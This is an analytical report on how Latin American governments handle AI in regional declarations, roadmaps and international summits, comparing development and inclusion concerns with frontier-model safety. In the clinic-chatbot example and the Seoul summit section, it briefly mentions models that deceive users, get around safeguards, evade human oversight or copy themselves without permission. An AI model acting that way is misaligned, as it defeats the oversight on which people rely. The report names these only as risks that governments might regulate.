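# Development, inclusion and safety in Latin American AI diplomacy

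## The two framings and where Latin America stands in AI

Latin American AI diplomacy consists of the declarations, votes, summit statements and joint programmes through which the region's governments deal with AI, both among themselves and with the rest of the world. It is still young, as ministers from the region held their first joint summit on AI ethics in Santiago, Chile, in 2023. Since then they have talked mostly about ethics, access, skills, the digital divide and digital sovereignty (a country's ability to choose, understand and control the technology it depends on). They have talked much less about the risk that the most powerful AI models could cause a disaster, which was the subject of a separate series of international summits that Britain opened, also in 2023.

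That gap could reflect silence, indifference or opposition. A text is silent if it leaves a subject out, and this alone reveals little about what its drafters think. A government is indifferent if it joins in when others raise the subject and then does nothing about it. It is opposed if it votes against a text or formally dissociates itself from one that others adopt, meaning that it refuses to be bound by the text or counted among its supporters.

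### One chatbot, two sets of questions

The development and inclusion framing of AI policy focuses mainly on access, skills, rights, inequality and national capacity, while the safety framing focuses mainly on preventing severe harm from the most capable models.

Suppose a health ministry rents a model from a foreign company and uses it to run a chatbot in a public clinic. Patients message the chatbot from their phones about symptoms, prescriptions and appointments. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), a yearly measure of how ready the region's countries are for AI, found that when governments there use AI to deal with citizens, they mostly use informational chatbots.

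An official focused on development and inclusion would ask whether the chatbot understands Quechua or Guaraní, whether it works on a cheap phone with little data, and whether rural patients get worse answers than urban ones. The official would also ask where the medical records go, whether the company may train on them, and whether the ministry's own staff can maintain the system or change supplier when the price goes up. Addressing these concerns takes money for internet connections and training, a data protection authority with enough staff, and perhaps a public computing centre.

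An official who thinks in terms of safety would ask about the model rather than the clinic. Did the company test, before release, whether the model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital network? Did anyone outside the company check the results? If the model turns out to deceive its users or evade its controls, whom must the company tell, and how fast? The clinic's director cannot answer these questions, and the ministry probably can't either. The answers would be the same if the clinic had never bought the model, which may also serve a bank in Toronto and a school in Seoul. Under the safety framing, a government needs a law that applies to the developer, a public body able to test models, or an arrangement with countries that have these things.

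Some harms don't fit clearly into either framing. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine could kill a patient, and any health ministry would take that seriously, whichever framing it favors. But the harm comes from one use in one place, and ordinary medical regulation can deal with it. A government can also adopt both framings at once. They compete mainly for officials' time and money.

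People who put development first also disagree about policy, because concern about inequality can lead to support for more rules, while concern about low investment can lead to support for fewer. José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, the head of the UN's economic commission for the region, warned in October 2026 that passive adoption of AI "may not only deepen dependencies but even expand existing gaps and inequalities", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026). Álvaro Soto and Rodrigo Durán, who direct the index, complain in their preface to the 2025 edition that the region often puts regulatory debates first, and that these may hold back useful technology.

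### Rules on models and rules on uses

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Companies in the United States and China build them, but no Latin American developer does. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, for example through weapons, mass cyberattack or loss of human control. Loss of human control means that people could no longer correct or switch off a system that acts against their wishes.

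Governments can regulate AI models themselves or how people use them. A model-level rule imposes duties on developers, such as testing a model before release, that apply whatever the model is later used for. A use-based rule imposes duties that depend on an AI system's purpose, such as hiring or policing.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both framings. For models, it defines a category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risk that arises from the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. For uses, the act lists recruitment as a high-risk area. A company that sells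 software for ranking job applicants must manage the product's risks, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. If an employer uses the same underlying model to write advertisements, the recruitment duties no longer apply, but the model developer's duties still do.

*Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025) found that most Latin American AI bills follow the EU's AI Act. They borrow its sorting of AI systems into levels of risk, with duties to match. A legislature can copy all of this without placing any duty on the developers of frontier models, so "European-style regulation" is a poor guide to whether a country has done anything about those models.

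### What "IA segura" can mean

Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both "safety" and "security", as Portuguese does with *segurança*. *Seguridad pública* is policing, *seguridad social* is welfare, and *ciberseguridad* is protection from hackers. When ministers call for *IA segura*, they may mean a model that will not help anyone build a weapon, a patient database that thieves cannot open, or an app that does not mislead pensioners, since the phrase covers all three.

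The 2025 edition of the index provides an example, since it has two English versions of the same preface. In the full English text, Soto and Durán want researchers to examine generative AI for "safety, and alignment with human objectives". The version in the executive summary (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025) uses "security" instead. Both words presumably translate *seguridad*. A reader who knows the English-language safety debate would notice "safety" next to "alignment", which in that debate means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Yet both versions go on to propose measures of data openness, traceability and explainability, which would help a ministry decide whether a tool is reliable but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

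The same difficulty arises in English. Levy Daniel, a researcher at the University of San Andrés in Argentina, wants regional agreements to take AI safety more seriously. Her examples are misleading answers in Spanish and the use of Latin Americans' personal data for training under weak privacy laws. Both are real harms, but under the definitions above they belong to development and inclusion. How often a declaration uses *segura* or "safe" is therefore weak evidence of whether it addresses safety. It is more useful to check whether the declaration sets out a duty that specifies who must do what, to which model, and when.

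### Who convenes the region

Four organisations convene the meetings that produce most of the joint texts. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, promotes the recommendation on the ethics of AI that its member states adopted in 2021. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, lends to the region's governments and has organised the ministerial summits on AI ethics with UNESCO. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) studies the region's economies and offers governments a common digital agenda, eLAC. SEGIB, the Ibero-American General Secretariat, supports the summits of Latin America's Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries, Spain, Portugal and Andorra.

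Of the four, ECLAC has done the most to measure the region's position, through the index it produces with Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). Its goal is economic. The aim of its December 2026 ministerial conference, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), was to move the region from only using AI to capturing some of the value it generates.

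### Use, investment and computing power

Latin Americans use AI a good deal but invest very little in it. Two figures from 2025, usually cited together, show this: the region accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI solutions but 1.12% of the world's AI investment. The investment figure is in the index, and the 14% is an ECLAC estimate published with the index in *Latin America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital* (2026) uses both figures as background to a debate on digital sovereignty around the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

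| Measure | Region's share of the world total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of generative AI apps | 15–20% | Soto and colleagues |
| Visits to AI solutions | 14% | ECLAC |
| Internet users | 11% | ECLAC |
| Population | 8.8% | Soto and colleagues |
| GDP | 6.6% | Soto and colleagues |
| AI investment | 1.12% | Soto and colleagues |

The 14% figure is an imperfect measure of AI use because it counts visits. It misses AI that runs inside other software and counts a student's homework question the same as a bank's fraud check. According to ECLAC, AI adoption in the region consists mostly of using ready-made products that require little technical skill. Business use is more limited. The 2026 edition of the index puts AI adoption at 27.6% among large companies and 6.8% among small ones.

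The investment figure, which covers the 19 countries in the 2025 index, is about a sixth of what the region's share of world GDP would suggest. In his foreword to the same edition, Salazar-Xirinachs cites another ECLAC study that found a fourfold shortfall. The exact ratio depends on the method, but both estimates show a wide gap.

Computing power is also scarce, and most of it is in Brazil. The 2025 index put Brazil's share of the region's total above 90%. In the 2026 edition, Brazil has 92% of processing capacity and 87.7% of graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used to train and run AI models, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026*. Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore have on average about 29 times more GPUs per million people than the region, according to the same edition. Most of these countries are middling powers in AI, and the gap would be far wider if the comparison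 included the United States.

How much this matters depends on what a government wants to do. At the launch of the 2026 index, Raúl Katz, formerly of Columbia University, judged that the region has enough capacity for the inference it will need until around the end of the decade (TeleSemana, 2026). Inference means running a finished model, as the clinic's chatbot does. Training a frontier model is well out of reach. Testing one falls somewhere in between. Outside evaluators can do much of the work through the developer's own interface, without a large computing centre, but they need skilled people and the developer's cooperation. The index's findings on skilled people are discouraging. Brazil and Mexico have 68% of the region's active AI researchers between them, and specialists have been leaving the region faster since 2022.

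Public money is also short. The Jamaica Gleaner reported that 85% of the 20 countries in the 2026 index have a national AI strategy in force or in preparation, but only Brazil's and Colombia's explicitly set aside a budget for AI.

### Four tests of support

A government's conduct is better evidence of whether it backs safety rules than its use of words like *segura*. Four kinds of conduct are worth looking for, and some require much more from a government than others.

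The easiest step for a government is to sign a political declaration, a joint statement that creates no legal duty. A minister may sign because neighbouring countries did, or out of courtesy to the host. As Levy Daniel points out, the regional agreements have no enforcement mechanism, and the next administration may drop what the last one signed. Refusing is more informative than signing because it attracts attention and annoys people.

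Voting for an international body commits a state somewhat further, because the vote is recorded under the country's name and the body can then act on its own under its mandate. But that mandate may cover anything from school connectivity to weapons, and a yes vote counts as support for safety only to the extent that the mandate covers it. A small state may also care more about having a seat than about what the body discusses.

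Legislating model-level duties at home is much harder. Legislators have to decide which models to cover, give an authority the power to enforce the law, and hold firm when companies warn that they will invest elsewhere. A strict law on AI in hiring would not pass this test, since it regulates a use. Neither would a law without mechanisms to carry it out. Peru passed the region's first AI law in July 2023, but Levy Daniel reports that civil society groups regard it as declaratory because it sets goals without concrete measures for reaching them.

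The strongest evidence is funding for the capacity to test models, usually through an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. An institute needs annual funding, access to the models, and engineers whom private companies also want to hire. A state that requires safety tests but has neither an institute nor a partner with one must take the developer's word for the results.

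A country can pass a harder test without passing an easier one. Britain set up its institute in 2023 without a statute on frontier models, and a poorer state could write duties into law and rely on other countries' test results. Passing the last test, by paying for model testing, shows that a government cares about the risk. A government that fails it may just be short of money, since only two in the region have budgeted for their AI strategies at all.

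## What the region's own declarations say

Latin American and Caribbean governments have agreed on six main joint texts about AI since 2023, all based on voluntary cooperation. Ministers approved them in Santiago (October 2023), Cartagena (August 2024), Montevideo (October 2024), Santo Domingo (June 2026), Madrid (November 2026) and São Paulo (December 2026). The Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo texts come from the ethics summits that UNESCO and CAF support. The Madrid text comes from the Ibero-American countries, and the São Paulo text is the latest edition of ECLAC's digital agenda.

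The ministers wrote a good deal about rights, skills, languages, data and computing power, but almost nothing about the most capable models, as far as the full texts and published summaries show. A government that wanted to regulate those models could still find some support in a few passages.

### Ethics as common ground

The full title of the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) gives its aim as promoting "an ethical artificial intelligence" in the region. Twenty countries signed it, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). They included Cuba, Venezuela, El Salvador and Paraguay, so governments with very different politics could evidently accept ethics as a heading. The summit also produced a working group. Chile led it for the first year, and officials in the group prepared the later roadmap.

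The Cartagena meeting, ten months after Santiago, was not a formal UNESCO summit, but it belonged to the same process. Seventeen countries put their names to the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, summarises the text in its database of AI policies. According to the OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026), the signatories made commitments in three areas:

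- On AI ecosystems, they agreed to exchange information about infrastructure and computing capacity, to promote AI in Spanish and Portuguese, and to share their experience of AI in the public sector.
- On education, they promised digital skills training, certification programmes and media literacy.
- On governance, they backed frameworks that respect human rights, including the protection of personal data, while fostering innovation.

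They also committed to coordinating their positions in international AI forums and to ensuring that international rules take account of the region's gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. A diplomat following this instruction in a negotiation on frontier models would know to request money, training and some allowance for weak regulators, but would have no guidance on whether developers should have to test their models before release.

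The group of countries behind these texts keeps changing. Venezuela, El Salvador and Mexico, the region's second-largest economy, signed in Santiago but not in Cartagena, where Panama, Guyana and Curaçao joined. The OECD's *Declaración de Santiago* names 15 countries at Montevideo. Argentina, which had signed in Cartagena two months earlier, is not among them, though the list may be incomplete. Only ten countries appear on all three lists: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay.

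### Safety between ethics and equity

Ministers meeting in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024 set the priorities that the ethics process still follows. The word "safety" appears once in the English version of the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), in one of the recitals that precede the decisions. In that recital, the ministers emphasise "the power of each country to establish its policies" according to its own interests, priorities and circumstances. They add that countries should not lose sight of wider governance, since AI has effects everywhere, "including ethics, safety and equity".

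The ministers mention safety as one of three examples of what AI affects, in a clause that qualifies a statement about national freedom. They do not specify whose safety they mean or what threatens it. The Spanish text presumably uses *seguridad*, which could equally mean security. Later in the same recital, they mention the risks of AI and single out only those to people's enjoyment of human rights.

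A government that wants to require developers to test their models can cite the declarations' emphasis on national power, and so can a government that wants no AI law at all. Neither could claim that the region has agreed on a common standard.

The ministers then adopted eight resolutions, none of which places a duty on a company. Four consist mainly of thanks and acknowledgements, though one also passes the leadership of the working group from Chile to Uruguay. In the other four, the ministers approved a roadmap, named its priority areas, made the working group a place for permanent dialogue and made the summit annual.

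The plan to meet every year failed at the first attempt. *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (Dominican Today, 2025) reported that the Dominican government planned to host the next summit on 2 and 3 October 2025. Ministers did not meet there until June 2026. The Montevideo roadmap covered 12 months, so it had expired about eight months before they replaced it, a long gap in a field where the best models change several times a year.

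### What the Montevideo roadmap contains

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) has five priority areas: governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, protection of vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. These are divided into 11 products, none of which concerns frontier models.

On governance, officials planned to map the region's existing AI rules, develop a method for designing new ones, and set up a subgroup on AI and disinformation. On skills, they planned a framework for AI literacy and a series of workshops for political leaders. On vulnerable groups, they planned to exchange experience, produce a guide on gender, and study racism in the use of AI for policing. On the environment, they planned a guide to using AI for disaster resilience and conservation, and a study of AI's water and electricity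 use. On infrastructure, they planned to study demand for high-performance computing and produce guidelines on governing the data that developers use to train algorithms.

Nearly all of these are documents, courses or meetings, partly because of how countries chose them. National officials consulted one another and then weighed feasibility, timing and the availability of technical assistance. UNESCO and CAF supply most of that assistance, and both know how to help a ministry write a strategy or train its staff, but neither tests models. A proposal for a regional evaluation team, with permanent engineers and access to foreign companies' systems, would have done badly on all three criteria even if every minister had liked it.

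The roadmap mentions large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, in two places. The environmental part cites them as an example of advanced models that consume a lot of electricity, and the infrastructure part cites them as a reason for the region to acquire more computing power of its own. The roadmap also states that generative AI poses significant challenges and lists the matters that call for safeguards: democracy, the rule of law, fundamental freedoms, human rights, privacy, digital security, intellectual property and disinformation. "Digital security" might include cyberattacks, but nothing on the list covers a model that helps someone build a weapon or that escapes its operators' control.

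The policing study also shows that a word search proves little without context. The roadmap uses the word "safety" only once, in the phrase "public safety" in the study's description. The phrase means policing, as does "public security" in the study's English title.

### From studies to a disinformation group

Ministers finally met in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, with more than 20 countries taking part. They approved a second roadmap, for 2026–2027, with the same five lines of work and another 12-month horizon. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. The roadmap's outputs include a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI, a rapid-response playbook, an open online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. It also includes studies and workshops on infrastructure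 and data sandboxes, which are controlled settings where organisations can try out new uses of data.

Most of this continues work from Montevideo. The disinformation subgroup has become a group of specialists, a course follows the planned guide on gender, and a standard follows the guidelines on data. The governments have kept their original list and made parts of it more practical. It is unclear whether they have funded it, because neither the OECD's summary nor the fullest press account, SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), gives a budget.

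The disinformation group is the most concrete of the new outputs. It will bring together technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations to monitor disinformation, collect evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. The playbook will set out how to react to an incident. For example, if a fake recording of a candidate spread two days before an election, an electoral authority might use the playbook to decide whom to call, who should examine the recording and how to warn voters. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the region is increasingly exposed to disinformation because it holds frequent elections and uses social networks heavily.

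This is serious work on a real harm, but it starts after someone has already used a model to deceive people. A model-level rule would apply earlier, for example by requiring developers to mark synthetic audio or make real voices harder to clone. The region's governments cannot easily impose such a rule on foreign companies when acting alone. They can train their own officials to respond, which may be one reason this process has made more progress on disinformation than on any other AI risk.

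Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, gave SciDev.Net a technical reason for caution about the group's prospects. She said there is no mathematical way to separate true from false in what generative models produce. If she is right, the specialists will have to rely on evidence about where content came from and how it spread, because automatic detection will not be enough.

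The sharpest criticism of the Santo Domingo text came from Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Republic in Uruguay, who pointed out that it also omits the word "sovereignty". By this he means using knowledge that people in the region generate for the region. Lecumberry, who was not at the summit, otherwise thought well of the roadmap, particularly its attention to disinformation.

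His criticism is fair, but the word was never very prominent in the ethics process. In the Montevideo declaration, ministers described their roadmap as an instrument to strengthen digital sovereignty, but the roadmap itself does not contain the term. A machine-learning professor named sovereignty when asked what the ministers had missed, and none of the three experts in SciDev.Net's article mentioned frontier models or catastrophic risk. They worried about bias, job losses, the exploitation of workers, the loss of regional historical memory and damage to democracy. The ministers' priorities were thus close to those of the specialists a journalist would naturally call.

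### Sovereignty in Madrid and São Paulo

Sovereignty had become the main theme by the end of 2026. Ibero-American ministers met in Madrid in November and agreed to create an Ibero-American AI Alliance, which they sent to the group's heads of state and government for adoption. The alliance is meant to strengthen its members' digital and cultural sovereignty, according to Europa Press's *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026).

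Under the first part of the Alliance, members will create a federated data space with no single regional database, in which each country decides what information it shares and on what terms. For example, a national archive in Peru could offer recordings in Quechua for AI training and attach conditions to their use.

The second part deals with language models. Members will work on a shared technical base that each country can adapt to its own languages, industries and public services. They will draw on existing projects: Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA, and Latam-GPT, which Chile leads. They aim to improve the models' performance in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages.

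The computing part is more modest. Members will list their existing computing resources and match them with projects that need them, but they do not have to build a new regional facility. Most of Latin America's processing capacity is in Brazil, so much will depend on what Brazil and the European members are willing to share.

Membership in the Alliance is voluntary, but a country that joins has to take an active part and make a public contribution, in money or in kind. This is more than the ethics declarations require of their signatories. Judged by conduct rather than words, the Alliance could become a better sign of commitment than any of the earlier texts, though the commitment would be to languages and capacity.

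At the same meeting, ministers signed the Madrid Declaration. They promised to put people at the centre of AI policy, to uphold the same rights in digital settings as elsewhere, and to promote cybersecurity and age-appropriate digital environments. They treated respect for rights as a complement to innovation because it makes people trust AI. *Seguridad* appears in a list of challenges, this time between inclusion and privacy. Óscar López, the Spanish minister who hosted the meeting, also spoke of AI that is *segura*, responsible and inclusive, but neither use of the word places a duty on anyone.

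Spain and Portugal are already subject to the EU AI Act's rules on AI models. Europa Press does not mention any such rules in its account of the Ibero-American text. A Latin American country could copy the EU's rules into its own law, but the Alliance does not appear to offer any help with this.

The Alliance does give its members a reason to learn about testing, because they will be developing models themselves. Before a health ministry uses an adapted Ibero-American model, someone will have to decide which tests it must pass and who runs them. Such a model will be far less capable than frontier models, and the tests will mostly cover accuracy, bias and the handling of personal data. Still, engineers who learn to evaluate it would gain some of the skills an AI safety institute needs.

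The São Paulo agenda, eLAC2028, followed on 2 December 2026. Twenty-four countries approved it, and Brazil took over the presidency, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). Governments have coordinated their digital policies through eLAC for more than twenty years, according to ECLAC's *eLAC*, and AI has gradually become a larger part of that work. The previous edition, eLAC2026, which ECLAC published in November 2024, had three main axes. One covered AI, innovation and other emerging technologies, and another covered governance and digital security. The new edition includes AI in its full name.

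eLAC2028 sets 36 objectives. eLAC2026 had 38, according to slides that CEPAL (2026), the Spanish acronym for ECLAC, presented in April. The small reduction is little indication of the agenda's ambition. According to 24 Horas, the objectives concern building the capacity and conditions for AI infrastructure and managing the economic and social changes that AI brings. TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026) names digital sovereignty as the regional priority in its headline.

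Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division of productive and business development, described sovereignty here as countries being better able to decide for themselves, buy technology in an informed way and avoid dependence on their AI suppliers. He advised them to have several suppliers. He also wanted countries that host foreign data centres to keep some ability to manage the data, so that they provide more than land. Llinás saw the region's best chances in applications for sectors such as farming, and in data centres that run on cheap, clean energy. He did not think it had to be present at every stage of the AI industry.

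The Madrid ministers combined this buyer's idea of sovereignty with Lecumberry's, which is a producer's. A statement at their press conference added a third element, that users should be able to understand the criteria by which AI systems work.

A buyer's sovereignty depends partly on access to test results, an implication for safety that Llinás did not draw. A ministry must know how a model behaves in tests to make an informed purchase, and developers hold most of that knowledge. Requiring them to test their models and disclose the results would therefore serve digital sovereignty as ECLAC understands it. Having several suppliers protects a country against price rises and lock-in, but does little against a weakness that all the leading models share.

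ECLAC's research for the São Paulo conference focused on economic questions. Going by their titles, one of its five documents was a guide to digital skills, and the others covered capturing value from AI, adoption by companies, the state of digital transformation, and high-performance computing. None was about model testing.

### The word search

The table below shows how much the declarations use the main terms of the safety and development framings. The Montevideo figures are counts from the full English texts. The entries for Cartagena, Santo Domingo, Madrid and São Paulo are based on summaries, so "not mentioned" is much weaker evidence that a term is absent than a zero count from a full text.

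| Text | Basis | Safety | Frontier or general-purpose models | Catastrophic or existential risk, loss of control | Evaluation | Inclusion | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, 2023 | Title and opening | No count | No count | No count | No count | No count | No count |
| Cartagena, 2024 | Summary by the OECD | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | As gaps in access | Not mentioned |
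| Montevideo declaration, 2024 | Full text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, counting "inclusive" | 1 |
| Montevideo roadmap, 2024 | Full text | 1, meaning policing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, as "inclusive" | 0 |
| Santo Domingo, 2026 | Summary by the OECD | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | As equitable access | Absent, according to Lecumberry |
| Madrid, 2026 | Summary by Europa Press | As *seguridad* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
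| eLAC2028, 2026 | Summary by 24 Horas | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

The zeros for Montevideo are reliable, though the roadmap uses the adjective "safe" twice, both times about the safe and responsible use of AI. The counts for inclusion and sovereignty are lower than the usual description of the region would suggest. Inclusion appears mostly through specific topics, such as the studies on gender, race and skills. "Ethics" and related words occur ten times in the declaration, mostly in the names of meetings and documents.

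The Montevideo texts do not use the word "evaluation", but they do contain "assessment", in the names of two UNESCO methods. The Ethical Impact Assessment helps officials examine a particular AI project, and the Readiness Assessment Methodology measures how well prepared a country is to govern AI. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a paper by civil-society groups, lists 14 countries and territories in the region that have completed the readiness exercise, including Brazil and Antigua and Barbuda. In the safety framing, "evaluation" usually means that experts test a model's capabilities, whereas experts in the region's ethics process have mostly assessed governments.

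### Passages that could support rules on models

Some of the wording in the Montevideo declaration is broad enough to cover developers. Ministers wrote of risks from "the development and use of AI", and of risks and adverse impacts at all stages of the technology's life cycle. A government could reasonably argue that its neighbours have already recognised risks at the development stage, and that testing a model before release is one way to deal with them. But the wording is in the recitals and does not commit anyone to testing.

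The roadmap's governance chapter describes regulation as essential to prevent harm and calls for clear responsibilities among the different actors in AI. Those actors must include the companies that develop models. The roadmap also takes two UN General Assembly resolutions as inputs to regional discussions, one of them on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development.

The best opportunity to get governments to consider model-level rules is the roadmap's planned method for designing AI regulation and supervising compliance, which UNESCO and CAF offered to help any country apply. If the method included a step where officials decide which duties belong to a model's developer and which to the organisation using it, every government that followed it would have to consider model-level rules, even if it rejected them. If the method instead began from a list of sensitive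 uses, as most of the region's bills do, the question might never arise. The roadmap calls only for a method that fits the circumstances of the region's governments, which leaves both approaches open.

None of these passages sets out who must do what, to which model, and when. But nothing in the Montevideo texts rejects model-level rules or reserves a right to ignore them, so "silence" is the right word for Montevideo, and probably for the other texts.

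The silence is hard to interpret because the ministers work by consensus, and a single government that dislikes a subject can keep it out of the final text. A subject may be missing because all the signatories are indifferent to it, or because one firmly opposes it while several quietly support it. Votes and national laws are better for telling these cases apart.

### Civil-society groups went further

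On 24 June 2026, the day before the Santo Domingo summit opened, civil-society organisations and universities met to discuss a common position for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The regional centre of Globethics, an international ethics organisation, coordinated the work. Thirty organisations from ten countries contributed to the position, along with groups that work across borders. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final paper, including CENIA, the Chilean centre behind the region's AI index.

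Most of the paper fits the development and inclusion framing. Its signatories openly give priority to harms that have already happened, but "without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models and agentic systems". Agentic systems carry out tasks with little human intervention. The signatories also want governments to prepare for dual-use risks, which arise when a capability has both peaceful and harmful applications. Neither concern appears in the ministerial texts or summaries.

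Globethics and the other signatories recommend a binding international instrument with a monitoring body, to which states would report regularly. They propose regional audit laboratories that would test, evaluate and certify AI systems, recognise one another's results and cooperate with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They want independent bodies to check systems so that governments need not rely on developers' assessments. These checks would cover the whole supply chain, including pre-trained models. The signatories also call for suitable accountability rules for frontier and agentic systems.

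The signatories base their argument for regional testing on inclusion rather than catastrophic risk. A model that performs safely in English may perform worse in Guaraní or in Caribbean creoles, and a laboratory in California has little reason to check. Regional laboratories would test systems with data that represent the region's own languages and populations. Together they would be close to a network of safety institutes. A minister who cares about digital sovereignty could accept this argument without changing priorities.

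Two of the paper's other proposals would place model-level duties on frontier developers to promote inclusion rather than safety. The signatories would require these developers to report how well their models cover different languages and to help pay for digitising indigenous and creole languages. A Latin American government could therefore support quite demanding rules on frontier developers and still have no policy on severe harm.

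The paper's red lines, by contrast, all concern how AI is used. The signatories call for bans on seven kinds of practice, including lethal autonomous weapons, mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing based on profiling. They do not propose banning dangerous model capabilities themselves. The paper also does not use the terms "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" or "loss of control".

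The signatories take only one figure from the main international survey of AI safety research, and it concerns sexual deepfakes, which mostly target women. They cite the source as a 2025 "International Security Report", almost certainly the International AI Safety Report with *seguridad* translated back into English as "security".

How much the paper weakens the case for calling the ministers silent depends on what one expects of them. The signatories addressed it to the UN meeting in Geneva, so the ministers did not formally reject it. But its ideas were circulating around the summit with the support of a prominent research centre, and the known outputs of the Santo Domingo roadmap include no regional model testing and nothing on frontier systems. Lack of awareness is therefore a less convincing explanation for these omissions than it was in 2023.

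### A call for one voice

In São Paulo, Llinás argued that Latin America should speak "with one voice" on AI in international forums despite its ideological differences, 24 Horas reported. The Cartagena signatories had promised something similar in 2024, and the civil-society groups also believe that common positions would give the region more weight in negotiations.

The joint texts contain plenty of material for that voice to use on access to computing power, training data and languages. But if the talks turned to frontier models, delegates might have to decide, for example, how much computing power a developer may use in training before outside testing becomes compulsory. They would have no agreed regional position on this, and each would have to ask for instructions from home. Some might receive none, and others might receive instructions that conflict. Unity has been hard to keep even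 when duties on developers were not under discussion. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves in Madrid only weeks before Llinás made his appeal.

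## What Latin American governments signed at the AI summits, the G20 and BRICS

Outside their own region, Latin American governments have signed texts that directly address severe risk from frontier models. The most explicit come from the AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and that continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). All four produced political declarations. Brazil also chaired the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025, which gave it strong influence over what both groups wrote about AI.

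These texts help to interpret the absence of severe risk from the regional declarations. The hosts of the early summits had already included severe risk in the text, and a Latin American government only had to accept it or stay away.

### Severe risk at Bletchley Park and Seoul

Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries among the 28 at Bletchley Park. They and the other governments affirmed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned problems of control, where a model does something its developers did not intend.

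The governments also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluation. This is close to the idea behind a model-level rule, but the governments only encouraged developers to be open about their plans. Each government remained free to choose its own approach, and Brazil and Chile did not promise to legislate.

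Chile hosted the Santiago ethics summit weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. It then led the working group that prepared the Montevideo roadmap, which contains nothing on frontier models. Chilean officials almost certainly knew about the subject, but they may have disagreed with the declaration or thought a regional ethics process was the wrong place to address frontier models.

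Chile and Mexico were among the 27 countries behind the AI Seoul Summit's far more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement describes two ways a model could pose severe risks. It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or acquiring chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

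In the statement, ministers recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". This does not currently affect Chile or Mexico, because neither has a frontier developer. But ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. That applies to both Chile and Mexico, where the leading chatbots are available. To act on it, Mexican officials would have to decide what a foreign developer must show before it offers a new model to Mexican users. The statement creates no legal duty to do so, but Chile and Mexico accepted that governments have a role in managing the risks of frontier models even if their countries only import them.

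The ministers agreed that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, an argument that suits the region as well. Civil-society groups made much the same case for regional audit laboratories two years later.

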